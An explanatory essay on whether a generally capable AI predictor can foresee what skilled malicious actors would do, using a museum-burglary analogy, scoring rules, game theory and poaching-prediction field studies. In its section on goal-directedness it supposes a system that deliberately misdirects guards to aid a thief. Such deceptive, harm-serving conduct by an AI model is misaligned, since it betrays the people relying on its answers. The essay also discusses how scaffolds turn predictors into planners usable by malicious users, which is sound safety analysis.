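# Can a capable AI predict what a capable malicious actor would do, and why does it matter for safety?

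## The argument and the terms it uses

A museum can look for weak points in its security by asking an AI system how a skilled thief would rob it. A good answer describes the way in and the hour the thief would most likely choose, and what the guards would probably miss. That answer would be as useful to a thief who asked the same question as to the museum's head of security.

The case is a small version of a question in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Developers want systems that predict the world well, and the world includes a few skilled people who mean harm. A system that can predict what those people would do seems to contain the knowledge of how to do it. Good and bad uses already overlap in today's general-purpose systems. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a system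 which summarises scientific literature might also help malicious actors plan attacks.

### The argument in steps

In this report, a predictor is a system that gives probabilities for what will happen or what is true.

1. A generally good predictor will predict agents well, including hostile and skilled ones.
2. To predict what a skilled planner will do in a new situation, a system has to work out, at least in part, which actions would serve the planner's ends.
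3. So the predictor can find harmful plans.
4. A user, a scaffold (ordinary software that puts questions to the model and acts on the answers), further training, or an aim of the system's own can draw on that ability.

If all this holds, safety cannot rest on the system not knowing how to do harm.

The word "generally" limits the claim to systems that cover nearly every subject. A model that only forecasts tomorrow's visitor numbers doesn't need to model burglars. For the broader systems, the claim looks reasonable because records of the world include thieves and fraudsters along with everyone else. But skilled criminals are a tiny part of those records, so a system could have an excellent average score and still be poor at predicting them.

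The step about planners matters most when the system has no past example to copy. If the thief repeats last year's burglary, the system can rely on the police report. But if the museum opened a new wing last month and no one has burgled it yet, the system has to use the floor plan and the thief's goals to work out what the thief would do. Researchers call the reverse step, inferring someone's goals from their actions, inverse planning. The argument includes the qualifier "at least in part" because rules of thumb might partly suffice.

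Only one of the four routes in premise 4 has to be open. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and the scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build a predictor with no goals, openly acknowledges that one of them is easy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that you can ask an honest predictor how likely a given action is to achieve the user's goal. Asking this about every candidate action gives you a policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to do. His interviewer recalled that critics had once raised this as an objection to the plan. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly argues that access to a model that only predicts what a set of cameras will show is still quite powerful, even if using it directly for planning isn't safe.

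### The main objection

These premises do not show that the system pursues harm. A security consultant can describe a burglary in detail without committing one.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, base their whole proposal on the difference between a predictor that honestly predicts agents' actions and their consequences and an agent that shades its predictions to influence events. On their account, a predictor can model people's planning and deception in any amount of detail and still only be describing the world.

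The objection is right that a system need not pursue what it predicts, but the argument's conclusion is about ignorance as a safeguard. A thief who uses the system can defeat that safeguard whether or not the system cares about the outcome. Bengio and colleagues accept this. They exclude deliberate human misuse from their guarantees, and they write that the guarantees do not preclude using the predictor as part of a system that acts. The two sides still have to settle whether a system that predicts very well tends to acquire an aim of its own. The answer affects how much danger remains when every outside user is honest.

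### What the terms mean

A predictor is a system that its developers train to output accurate probabilities for what will happen or what is true. Given the museum's question, it might output 80 percent for the skylight and 20 percent for the loading dock. The thief represents a capable malicious actor, meaning a person, group or AI system that aims to cause serious harm and is good at choosing actions that cause it.

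A system's capability is what it can do if someone asks it to or something drives it to, while its propensity is what it tends to do on its own. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction. People confuse the two most often when a system refuses a request. If the museum's assistant declines to discuss burglary, that is evidence about its propensity, but we still don't know whether it could have named the skylight.

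Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model the distinction between capability and propensity mathematically. In their model, the chance of success on a task rises steadily with capability, whereas a propensity has a range in which the system does well, and the system fails when the propensity is too weak or too strong. For example, a museum's assistant that is too wary of the subject is no use to the head of security, and one that is too forthcoming will coach anybody. They shifted the tendencies of language models from six families in either direction and found that capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The tendencies were mild, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, so the result supports keeping the two concepts separate but is little evidence about malice.

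A system is goal-directed if it chooses its outputs because of the outcomes they lead to, and changes them when circumstances change so that the outcome still comes about. A change of output alone doesn't show that a system is goal-directed. Suppose the museum bricks up the skylight. The thief, who is goal-directed, switches to the loading dock. The predictor's answer also switches to the loading dock, because that is now the accurate answer. One also has to look at what happens when the guards act on the answer. A system that aimed at the theft would send the guards to the wrong door whenever that helped the thief.

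Bengio and colleagues offer a statistical sign of intention, which is that behaviour reliably produces an outcome it would have a vanishingly small chance of producing if it were not aimed at that outcome. For example, one misdirected patrol is an error, but a year of such errors would be hard to attribute to chance if each one left open the door that a thief used that night.

A scaffold is ordinary software that sends questions to a model and acts on the answers. The museum could write a short program that lists a hundred possible patrol rotas every evening, gets the predictor's estimate of the chance of a theft under each, and sends the rota with the lowest chance to the guards' phones. The program and predictor together are goal-directed, though the predictor itself is not. A thief could use the same predictor, unaltered, in a program that lists ways in and picks the one most likely to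 succeed.

### How to score a prediction

The usual measure of accuracy is log loss, which penalizes a prediction by minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what actually happened. With base 2, the unit is the bit. Suppose the predictor gave an 80 percent chance that the thief would come through the skylight and a 20 percent chance that the thief would come through the loading dock. The penalty is −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits, if the thief came through the skylight, and −log₂ 0.2, or 2.32 bits, if the thief came through the loading dock. The penalty would be zero if the predictor had given 100 percent to what happened, and infinite if it had given 0 percent.

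*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, explains the use of a logarithm by first trying a simpler rule, which rewards the system in proportion to the probability it gave to the truth. If a thief chooses the skylight eight times in ten, answering "80 percent" earns an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (The page prints 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) Answering "100 percent" earns 0.8, so the simpler rule encourages overconfidence. Log loss, where lower is better, favors the accurate answer. Answering "80 percent" gives an average loss of 0.72 bits, compared with 0.92 for "95 percent" and 1 for "50 percent."

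With logarithmic scoring, the penalty for a combined prediction is also the sum of the penalties for its parts. Suppose the predictor gives 80 percent to the skylight and, if it is the skylight, 50 percent to a weekend, and both come true. Scored as two questions, the penalty is 0.32 + 1 = 1.32 bits, the same as for a single question, "skylight at the weekend", with a probability of 40 percent. According to the same page, no other scoring rule both rewards honest probabilities and gives the same total however the question is divided. This is also why skilled predictors end up agreeing with one another, while skilled planners need not, since they may want opposite things.

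Log loss rewards a model for predicting hostile experts, even when the knowledge required is dangerous, but the average reward is small if such experts are rare in the data. Suppose there are sixteen possible ways into a building. A model that gives each way equal probability has a loss of 4 bits on every burglary. A model that gives 80 percent to the route a skilled thief picks has a loss of 0.32 bits, an improvement of 3.68. But if only one case in a million is a skilled burglary, the average improvement is under four millionths of a bit per case, and a model with limited capacity may learn other things first.

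### How language models learn, and what "next word" leaves out

Most of the systems this argument concerns are language models, which developers build in the stages described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text from the tokens before it, and scores the predictions by log loss. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it would have predicted that batch slightly better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. A base model continues text, so if it is given the museum's question, it may well continue with the next page of a thriller instead of answering it.

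Post-training turns this into an assistant. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human ratings, or from an automatic check that mathematics is correct or that code works. The result is no longer a pure predictor, because it has learned to produce answers that score well. Developers then combine the model with web access, memory, filters that block harmful requests, and a scaffold that lets it plan and act over many steps. The four routes in premise 4 therefore have familiar counterparts in how assistants are built, except perhaps for an aim of the system's own, which no developer adds on purpose.

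Language models are pre-trained to predict the next word. People often answer worries about such systems by saying that this is all they do, but that doesn't describe what the models have learned. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* explains the difference by comparing training to evolution. Selection for survival and reproduction shaped the human brain, yet someone doing arithmetic is not thinking about reproduction. In the same way, training on prediction shaped the model's internal structure without dictating its form. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, a plain case of next-token prediction. They found that the model tracks its place in the line using helix-like structures that nobody designed, which sit in a six-dimensional space, and that it rotates them to compare quantities.

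Suppose a model is trained on a news report about a burglary and must predict what follows "the thieves had come in through". Word statistics favour "a window". But if earlier paragraphs mention bars on every window and building work on the roof, a model that connects these details will make a better prediction. Predicting one word can also require looking several steps ahead. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of predicting the next move in a chess game.

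Predicting a text can also take more skill than writing it did. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) gives the example of a web page that lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever wrote the page only had to multiply. A model predicting the page from left to right has to factor each number, which is far harder, and Yudkowsky grants that it won't manage this for large primes. His other example is an actress who plays you accurately enough to reproduce your mistakes. She has to know which mistakes you would make, but she need not be prone to them herself.

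Several people who commented on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* thought its argument proved less than it seemed to, because what log loss would reward in the limit tells you little about what a real model, with limited size and limited text, will learn. One doubted that current designs could ever predict that well, and added that even if they did, they would use the ability to predict text, which might harm no one. Yudkowsky replied that he was answering a narrower claim, that a system which learns from human text cannot become smarter than the people who wrote it. His examples seem to refute that claim, but they don't show how well any actual model predicts what a thief would do, which only measurement can settle.

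Another commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* said the debate was already losing practical importance in 2024, because developers no longer train models only on human text. They also use synthetic data and reinforcement learning. When the reward depends on whether a proof is valid or a program runs, the skill of human writers doesn't limit how capable the model can become.

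## What can be predicted about a capable opponent

The argument's first premise is that a generally good predictor will predict agents well, including hostile and skilled ones. This is harder to defend for skilled agents. A master thief, for example, is dangerous partly because the thief finds ways in that nobody else has thought of, and those are hard to predict.

### Vinge's principle

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on the AI alignment reference website Arbital, opens with his recollection of the editor John Campbell's rejection letter: "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To know what such a character would do next, Vinge would have had to be as clever as the character.

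Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in every position, you could make those moves yourself and do as well against Kasparov as it did. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't play that well, so even they couldn't predict all its moves.

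The rule also applies in reverse, which supports the argument about harmful plans. A system that could name the exact route a master thief would take into any building could plan burglaries as well as the thief could.

A reader commenting on the page objected that anyone could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper, given an enormous amount of time. That is true, but the procedure is then as good at chess as Deep Blue, because it is the same program run by hand. The method also doesn't help predict human thieves, since nobody has a thief's program to run.

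The rule has exceptions. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so nobody can surprise an experienced player. Some chess positions have only one sensible move, so even a beginner can predict what a grandmaster will play. A system could therefore predict most of an expert's choices and still miss the few that make the expert better than everyone else.

Being more skilled than the opponent isn't enough to predict them exactly either. A grandmaster watching a beginner sees the best move, but the beginner may well play something else. Like the actress in Yudkowsky's example, the predictor has to know which mistakes this particular person makes.

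### Four targets of prediction

Someone who can't predict a strong player's moves can still predict the likely outcome. *Belief in Intelligence*, on the website Read the Sequences, gives the example of a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport. The passenger doesn't know which way the friend will turn at each junction, but does know that they will arrive. The essay also applies this to chess. If you are too weak a player to predict Kasparov's moves any differently from a lesser grandmaster's, believing that Kasparov is better means expecting him to win.

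As an agent gets more capable, we become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of where they will lead. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. How well the museum can predict its thief therefore depends on whether it wants to know the thief's exact actions or their outcome.

| What the museum asks for | Example | Skill the predictor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action | The skylight, on Tuesday night | At least the thief's, if the answer is to be right in every building |
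| A distribution over actions | 80 percent skylight, 20 percent loading dock | None for honest probabilities, but more skill makes them sharper |
| The kind of plan | The thief will study the building first | Enough to see what would help with most aims |
| The outcome | The thief will get in | None at burglary, but the predictor must know the thief's aim and how good the thief is compared with the guards |

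It is easy to give calibrated probabilities for an opponent's moves. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, you can give each of them 5 percent, and over many such positions, moves given 5 percent will be played 5 percent of the time. But this forecast has a log loss of 4.32 bits per move. Correctly narrowing the choice to four equally likely moves reduces the loss to 2 bits, but this requires knowing something about chess or about Deep Blue.

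Probabilities for single moves can also leave out much of what you know. Arbital describes a hypothetical player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you would have given for Deep Blue. Your forecast for the next move would be the same for both players, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and would have a much better chance against RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, you have probably missed something. For the same reason, a predictor that estimated a thief's chance of success by combining its guesses about each step could underrate the thief.

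The kind of plan a capable opponent will use is often easier to predict than the opponent's aim. Arbital suggests that if we found a well-designed alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Similarly, a museum can expect a skilled thief to plan a way out without knowing which painting the thief is after.

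To predict the outcome, you have to know what the agent wants. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a contest about the future of AI, argue that we usually don't know what an AI system wants. If a system's goal is just a summary of what it tends to do, predicting its behaviour from the goal is circular. If the system learned its goal in training, we can't be sure what it learned. In their example, a robot that learns to find the red square in a maze may start painting the ground red once it is outside and has some paint. A malicious actor, by definition, aims at serious harm, and knowing this is enough for a rough forecast, but not for predicting which harm.

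An outcome forecast, such as "a skilled thief would get in," is also the least useful to a criminal because it doesn't include a method. The concern about harmful plans therefore applies to more detailed predictions, which are the ones that take skill to make.

### A guarding game

Some uncertainty has nothing to do with skill. Suppose the museum has two doors. Door A leads to goods worth 3, and door B to goods worth 1. Each night the thief tries one door and the guard covers one. If they choose the same door, the thief gets nothing. The museum's losses are then:

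| | Guard covers A | Guard covers B |
|---|---|---|
| Thief tries A | 0 | 3 |
| Thief tries B | 1 | 0 |

A guard who always covered A would lose 1 every night to a thief who knew it, and a guard who always covered B would lose 3. So the guard should choose at random. Let q be the probability that the guard covers A. The thief can expect 3(1 − q) from door A and q from door B. The thief will choose the door with the larger expected value, so the guard does best to make the two equal. That gives 3(1 − q) = q, so q = 3/4, and the thief can expect 0.75 from either door.

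Let p be the probability that the thief tries A. The museum expects to lose 1 − p if the guard covers A and 3p if the guard covers B. The thief makes these equal by choosing p = 1/4. The thief therefore mostly goes for the poorer door, which the guard mostly leaves uncovered. With these mixes, neither side can do better by changing only its own, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

Suppose a perfect predictor has all of this information, including the fact that the thief tosses two coins each evening and tries door A only if both land heads. It still can't determine which door the thief will try tonight. Its uncertainty is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.415 = 0.81 bits, which is not far below the 1 bit of a fair coin toss. A more intelligent system would do no better unless it could predict how the coins would land.

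The predictor can calculate the expected loss exactly. The museum loses nothing on 6 nights in 16, loses 1 on 9 nights, and loses 3 on 1 night, for an average of 0.75 per night. The predictor can't predict tonight's loss exactly, but the total over a hundred nights should be about 75.

According to Sakai, an economist at Shiga University, Oskar Morgenstern was puzzling in 1928 over the duel between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, in which each tries to out-think the other. Holmes is on a train to Dover that stops at Canterbury, with Moriarty behind him, and Holmes dies if they get off at the same station. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* explains the solution that Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1944. They scored Holmes's death at −100, escape to the Continent through Dover at 50, and getting off safely at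 Canterbury at 0. Holmes should then go on to Dover 40 percent of the time and Moriarty 60 percent of the time. This gives Holmes a 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 percent chance of dying, so we can calculate the risk precisely without knowing where either man will get off.

Prediction helps the defender when the opponent randomizes with the wrong probabilities. If the thief tosses only one coin and tries each door half the time, a guard who knows this can stand at door A every night and cut the expected loss from 0.75 to 0.5. How far real people depart from the ideal probabilities is an empirical question.

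### Facts the predictor doesn't have

The calculation assumed everyone knows what the goods are worth to everyone else. Suppose instead that the thief has a private buyer who will pay 9 for the goods behind door A. If the guard covers A three quarters of the time, the thief expects 2.25 from door A and 0.75 from door B, so the thief tries A every night. A predictor without information about the buyer still gives door A a probability of only 25 percent, so its log loss is 2 bits every night.

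Its forecast of the museum's loss is still right. The museum values those goods at 3, so it loses 3 × ¼ = 0.75 on average. The guard's mix caps the expected loss at 0.75 whatever the thief wants, as long as the thief has only these two doors. If the thief has a key to a third door the museum has forgotten, the cap no longer holds. Not knowing the thief's resources can therefore spoil the forecast of the loss, whereas not knowing what the thief wants spoils only the forecast of the action.

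Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove that a predictor sometimes can't learn such facts by watching. They start with matching pennies, a game in which two players each turn a coin to heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they don't. When the prize is a dollar, each player should choose heads or tails with equal probability, and each can predict the other's probabilities. Foster and Young then replace the dollar with snacks, such as an ice cream cone or a milk shake, that depend on which sides the coins show, so neither player knows how much the other wants each prize.

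Suppose the second player seems to be alternating, and the first predicts tails and plays tails. If the second player is also a good predictor, she predicts this and plays heads, so the first player's prediction was wrong. Both players can be right only if at least one of them is choosing at random. But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both options are worth exactly the same to her. If the values she places on the outcomes could have been any numbers in a range, the chance of an exact tie is zero, so at least one player is predicting badly.

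That version assumes players who think only about the current round. Foster and Young extend the result to players who plan ahead, showing that in a class of such games at least one player never learns to predict opponents' behavior, whatever learning method the players use. According to the preprint, the predictions are bad in almost every round, but the published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* claims only that they are bad a positive fraction of the time.

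The theorem assumes that both players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's moves. It also concerns predictors who are playing the game themselves. Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may still find regular averages. An AI system that the museum consults in private is closer to an outside observer, at least until the guards act on its answer and the thief notices.

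### Behaviour in a new setting

Predictors often have to say what someone will do in a situation where nobody has seen them act. *Computational Rationalization* (2011), a paper on inferring people's motives from how they play games, warns that there is little hope of predicting players in a new game without some assumption about those motives. Even knowing someone's motives may not be enough to predict what they will do.

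Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how well an observer can predict an agent's decisions after something in its environment changes. The agent always picks the decision that looks best according to its internal model of the world. The observer has watched the agent in the original environment and knows what followed from each decision there. Under an assumption called grounding, the agent's model is also correct about those consequences. The agent is "weakly predictable" if the observer can rule out at least one decision after the change, and "strongly predictable" if the observer can rule out all but one.

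In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In the past data, 40 percent of patients have a certain blood pressure. Among them, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Then everyone takes a second drug that sets their blood pressure to that level. The observer can't tell whether treatment 1 is still the better choice, because the other 60 percent of patients may differ in ways nobody recorded, and the data don't show how they respond at this blood pressure.

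Bellot and colleagues describe two internal models an AI could have that fit the past data equally well. In one, treatment 1 would now work for 80 percent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 percent. In the other, treatment 1 would work for 40 percent and treatment 0 for 80 percent. The observer can't tell which model the AI has, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

The 40 percent of patients whose response we know add 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 to the advantage of treatment 1, and the rest could add anything from −0.6 to 0.6. So the advantage that the AI sees in treatment 1 is between −0.4 and 0.8. This range is somewhat narrower than the range of −1 to 1 without any data, but it still includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

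The general theorem gives an exact test, based on what the observer has seen, of whether they can rule out any decision when someone fixes part of the environment at a known value. If the test fails, there are always two internal models that fit the data but lead to different decisions. The observer is more likely to be able to rule out a decision if the new condition was common in the old environment, and watching the agent in several environments also helps. But if the observer and the agent know only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision from past behaviour.

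Real cases are usually harder to predict. In the medical example, the bottom of the range drops from −0.4 to −0.55 if the AI's model of the old environment is slightly wrong, by the amount Bellot and colleagues test. The range also widens if the AI wants something that only correlates with what the observer thinks it wants. If the two have no known connection, the observer can infer nothing from the AI's behaviour. A museum that knows a thief only from a few old burglaries has a similar problem, because it knows what the thief took but has to guess what the thief wanted.

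These limits apply to an observer who has only behaviour to go on. A broad predictor also has information about how buildings work and what stolen paintings sell for, and Bellot and colleagues show that knowing some of the causes at work narrows the range. I therefore think the theorem is a reason to expect gaps in a system's predictions of a skilled thief, especially in unusual places, but not a reason to think the system can't predict thieves.

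### What "could predict" can mean

If the actor is weaker than the predictor, the predictor may be able to name the actor's exact action much of the time. It is limited mostly by how much it knows about the person, including their false beliefs and bad habits. For example, an amateur thief who thinks the alarm is off will behave differently from one who knows it is on.

If the predictor is about as skilled as the actor, it can find most of the plans the actor would seriously consider and assign a probability to each. It often can't predict which one the actor will pick, because several may be about equally good or the actor may choose at random.

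If the actor is stronger, the predictor can still forecast the kind of plan, the likely outcome and a vague distribution over actions, but it will tend to miss the ideas that make the actor stronger. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and suspect that nobody can reliably predict an AI system more intelligent than themselves. They argue that no intelligent system can be certain what it will decide before it has thought the matter through. There can't be a simple method for predicting the system with certainty, because the system could use it on itself. They accept that predictions with probabilities are still possible, since people can be fairly sure, without much thought, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. The argument is therefore a problem for anyone who wants a proof that a system is safe, but the first premise only requires good probabilities.

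The premise is reasonable if "well" means as well as the predictor's skill and information allow, with some uncertainty that no predictor can remove. That uncertainty does little to protect the museum. In the guarding game, the perfect predictor can't say which door the thief will try, but it can tell any thief who asks that a break-in succeeds one time in four at door A and three times in four at door B.

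## How well AI systems predict hostile people

Wire snares are easy to hide, and a national park has far more ground than its rangers can search. Since 2014, researchers have been developing the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS), a system that predicts where poachers will set snares. PAWS divides a park into squares one kilometre wide and describes each by features such as its slope, its distance from rivers and villages, and how much rangers recently patrolled it. A model learns from several years of patrol records which kinds of square tend to have snares, then estimates the risk of snares in every square for the coming months.

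PAWS is a narrow predictor that its developers fit to one park at a time, so its results are only indirect evidence of how well a general-purpose AI system would predict hostile people. But it predicts the behavior of real poachers, and rangers can check its predictions in the field.

### Poachers in Uganda and Cambodia

*Evaluation of Predictive Models for Wildlife Poaching Activity*, by Gholami, Ford and colleagues, reports the first field test, which was small. Rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth park spent a month patrolling two areas that the model rated as risky and that rangers had seldom visited. They found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and a cache of ten antelope snares. In total, they recorded 25 signs of illegal activity, compared with a historical average of 2.28 a month in and around those areas. But 19 of the 25 were signs of trespassing, and rangers who search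 a neglected place harder than usual will probably find more there even if the model predicts poorly.

The second test had a comparison group. The researchers listed 544 possible patrol areas, each three kilometres by three, and called an area high-risk if the model predicted snares in at least five of its nine squares. They chose 5 high-risk areas and 22 low-risk ones, and didn't tell the rangers which were which. Over eight months, the rangers walked 130 kilometres in the high-risk areas and found snares 15 times, or 0.12 times per kilometre. They walked 322 kilometres in the low-risk areas and found snares 4 times, or 0.01 times per kilometre. The average for the whole park a year earlier was 0.04.

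All 15 finds in the high-risk areas came from two of the five, and three of the 22 low-risk areas also had snares. If chance had decided which five of the 27 areas had finds, two or more of them would have been high-risk 22 percent of the time. So the model sent rangers to two areas with many snares, but this test is weak evidence that it can sort areas by risk in general.

Gholami and colleagues didn't mark the high-risk areas on their published map, because they didn't want to give data to ivory poachers. They evidently thought the forecast could help a poacher as well as a ranger.

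In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) ran tests with three risk groups in Murchison Falls park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. In Srepok, they divided the sanctuary into blocks three kilometres wide and discarded the half that rangers had patrolled most. They then used the park manager's criteria, such as closeness to roads, to select five blocks from each of the top, middle and bottom fifths of the risk ranking. They again hid the ratings from the rangers. The table shows the number of patrolled one-kilometre squares where rangers found signs of poaching.

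| Test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | None |

The high-risk group had the highest share of squares with poaching every time. Xu and colleagues report that the differences were statistically significant in both parks.

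The Murchison Falls results are harder to interpret because the rangers searched some groups of squares more thoroughly. In the first test, they walked about 4 kilometres per high-risk square but only 1.3 per low-risk square. They found poaching in about 8 squares per 100 kilometres walked in the high-risk group and 16 per 100 kilometres in the low-risk group, the opposite of what the model predicted. This comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because a square counts only once however many snares it has, but the first test still provides little evidence that the predictions were accurate. Xu and colleagues think the rangers walked further in high-risk areas because they already had a sense of where poachers go. If so, the rangers knew part of what the model predicted before the test.

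The Srepok results are more convincing. In the first test there, rangers walked 104 kilometres in the high-risk blocks and 84 in the low-risk ones, and found no poaching in the low-risk blocks.

Xu and colleagues also trained the model on three years of past records and tested it on the fourth year. They measured how often it ranked a square with recorded poaching above one without, where random guessing would score 50 percent. The version they preferred averaged 70 percent in Murchison Falls, 72 percent in Queen Elizabeth and 78 percent in Srepok. The same kind of model scored 62 to 64 percent without a method that accounts for how thoroughly rangers had searched each square.

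### Where the poaching work stands now

Those field tests are more than seven years old. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), the PAWS team's summary of its work, describes plans to build the system into SMART, software that more than 800 protected areas use to record patrols. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) reported that any park downloading the next version of SMART would get the risk maps, but that the patrol-planning feature wasn't ready.

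*Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a more modern method, a generative model related to the ones that produce images. Models are scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for flagging more of the squares with poaching and raising fewer false alarms. The generative model averaged 0.411 in Murchison Falls and 0.205 in Queen Elizabeth, compared with 0.367 and 0.186 on the same records for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that is decades old. The generative model was only slightly better on average, and in some years a simpler neural network beat it.

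Better algorithms may not improve predictions much further while there is so little data. Kong and colleagues train on at most three years of records, because prices, staffing and land use change so quickly that older records are a poor guide to current poaching. They can't simply combine data from different parks, because poaching patterns differ too much between them. They have tested the model only on past records and have not yet run field pilots.

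Some other recent work is less closely tied to the observed behavior of real offenders. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) tests a way to infer poachers' aims from their choices, but the poachers are simulated. Each one chooses among 23 targets and tends to pick the better ones, with some randomness. A good score shows that the method can recover a rule written by a programmer, which is easier than understanding a person. *A Wrinkle in Space-Time* (Dilkina, 2026) uses machine learning to map where the illegal trade in pangolin scales might operate in Cameroon. The map includes likely hotspots that don't appear in existing records. Those predictions would be the most useful to an investigator, but they are not yet confirmed.

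The field tests also mostly concern one kind of offender. *Expand or better manage protected areas* (2025) contrasts people who set snares for food in dense forest with mobile poachers who hunt valuable species across open country. The mobile poachers may respond more to enforcement, so a map of last year's offences would probably predict their offences less well. They are also closer to the capable malicious actor that the argument is about.

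### Ordinary people and skilled players

Centaur, a model published in *Nature* in 2025, was built to predict human choices in general. Its developers further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model, on Psych-101, a collection of people's choices in psychology experiments (*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, 2026). In the preprint, *Centaur* (2024), they claim that it beat established models of human thinking in every comparison. Those models are a demanding baseline because psychologists designed them to explain how people think.

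Critics have mainly questioned what this success means. Centaur's developers present it as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) replies that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. According to the same critique, Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from humans.

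This objection weakens the first premise less than it weakens the theory of the mind, since a predictor can give good probabilities without explaining anything. The missing mechanism matters more in a new setting, where old patterns may not hold. Centaur is good evidence that a language model can learn to predict ordinary people across a range of tasks. But volunteers in a psychology experiment have little reason to hide what they will do next, and they aren't selected for skill at causing harm.

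Chess provides data on more skilled people. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result of perfect play. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Their data included 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by the strongest tournament players.

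Researchers tried to predict chess players' blunders from the player's rating, the time left on the clock and the difficulty of the position. Their simplest measures of difficulty were the number of legal moves and how many of those were blunders. Difficulty was a much better predictor than rating or time. A system may therefore be able to anticipate some of a skilled person's mistakes without knowing much about them. For a museum, this suggests that a predictor could learn more about where a burglar will go wrong from how confusing the floor plan is than from the burglar's record.

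However, Anderson and colleagues had two advantages that a museum lacks. They knew the right answer in every position, and they had to predict only whether a player would make a mistake, not which move the player would choose.

Opponents who adapt are harder to predict. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys methods for predicting opponents and partners in settings such as poker, negotiation and robot football. Early methods assumed the other agent's behaviour never changed. Later ones allow for some change, but the survey still lists changing behaviour as an open problem. Many methods also assume the predictor knows which facts the other agent bases its decisions on, or can work them out from past behaviour. Albrecht and Stone warn that predictions can be very unreliable when neither is true, as with the thief who has a private buyer.

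Poachers also adapt to patrols. Kong and colleagues cite evidence that heavier patrols reduce poaching in one area but move some of it to neighboring areas. A model trained only on past snare locations would keep sending rangers to places that poachers had just left.

### Forecasting attacks on computers

Khalifa University's *Strategic AI predicts cyberattacks long before the strike* describes a model that forecasts the volume of different types of cyberattack up to three years ahead, to give defenders time to develop the right tools. To test it, the researchers went back five years, had it forecast the following three, and compared the forecasts with what happened. According to the university, the predicted volumes were within 10 percent of the real ones.

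The university's account doesn't compare the model with a simpler method, so it is hard to know how impressive the model's accuracy is. If the volume of some type of attack barely changes from year to year, copying last year's number would work about as well. If the volume doubled during the test, getting within 10 percent would be impressive.

An excellent forecast of attack volumes may be little help in predicting what a particular attacker will do. Suppose 10,000 burglars each decide independently how to enter a building, with a 30 percent chance of choosing a window and a 70 percent chance of choosing a door. About 97 percent of the time, the number who choose windows will be within 100 of 3,000, an error of at most about 3 percent. The total is this predictable because the individual surprises mostly cancel out, as in the guarding game. But the best forecast for any one burglar is a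 30 percent chance of a window, and its average log loss is 0.88 bits, close to that of a coin toss.

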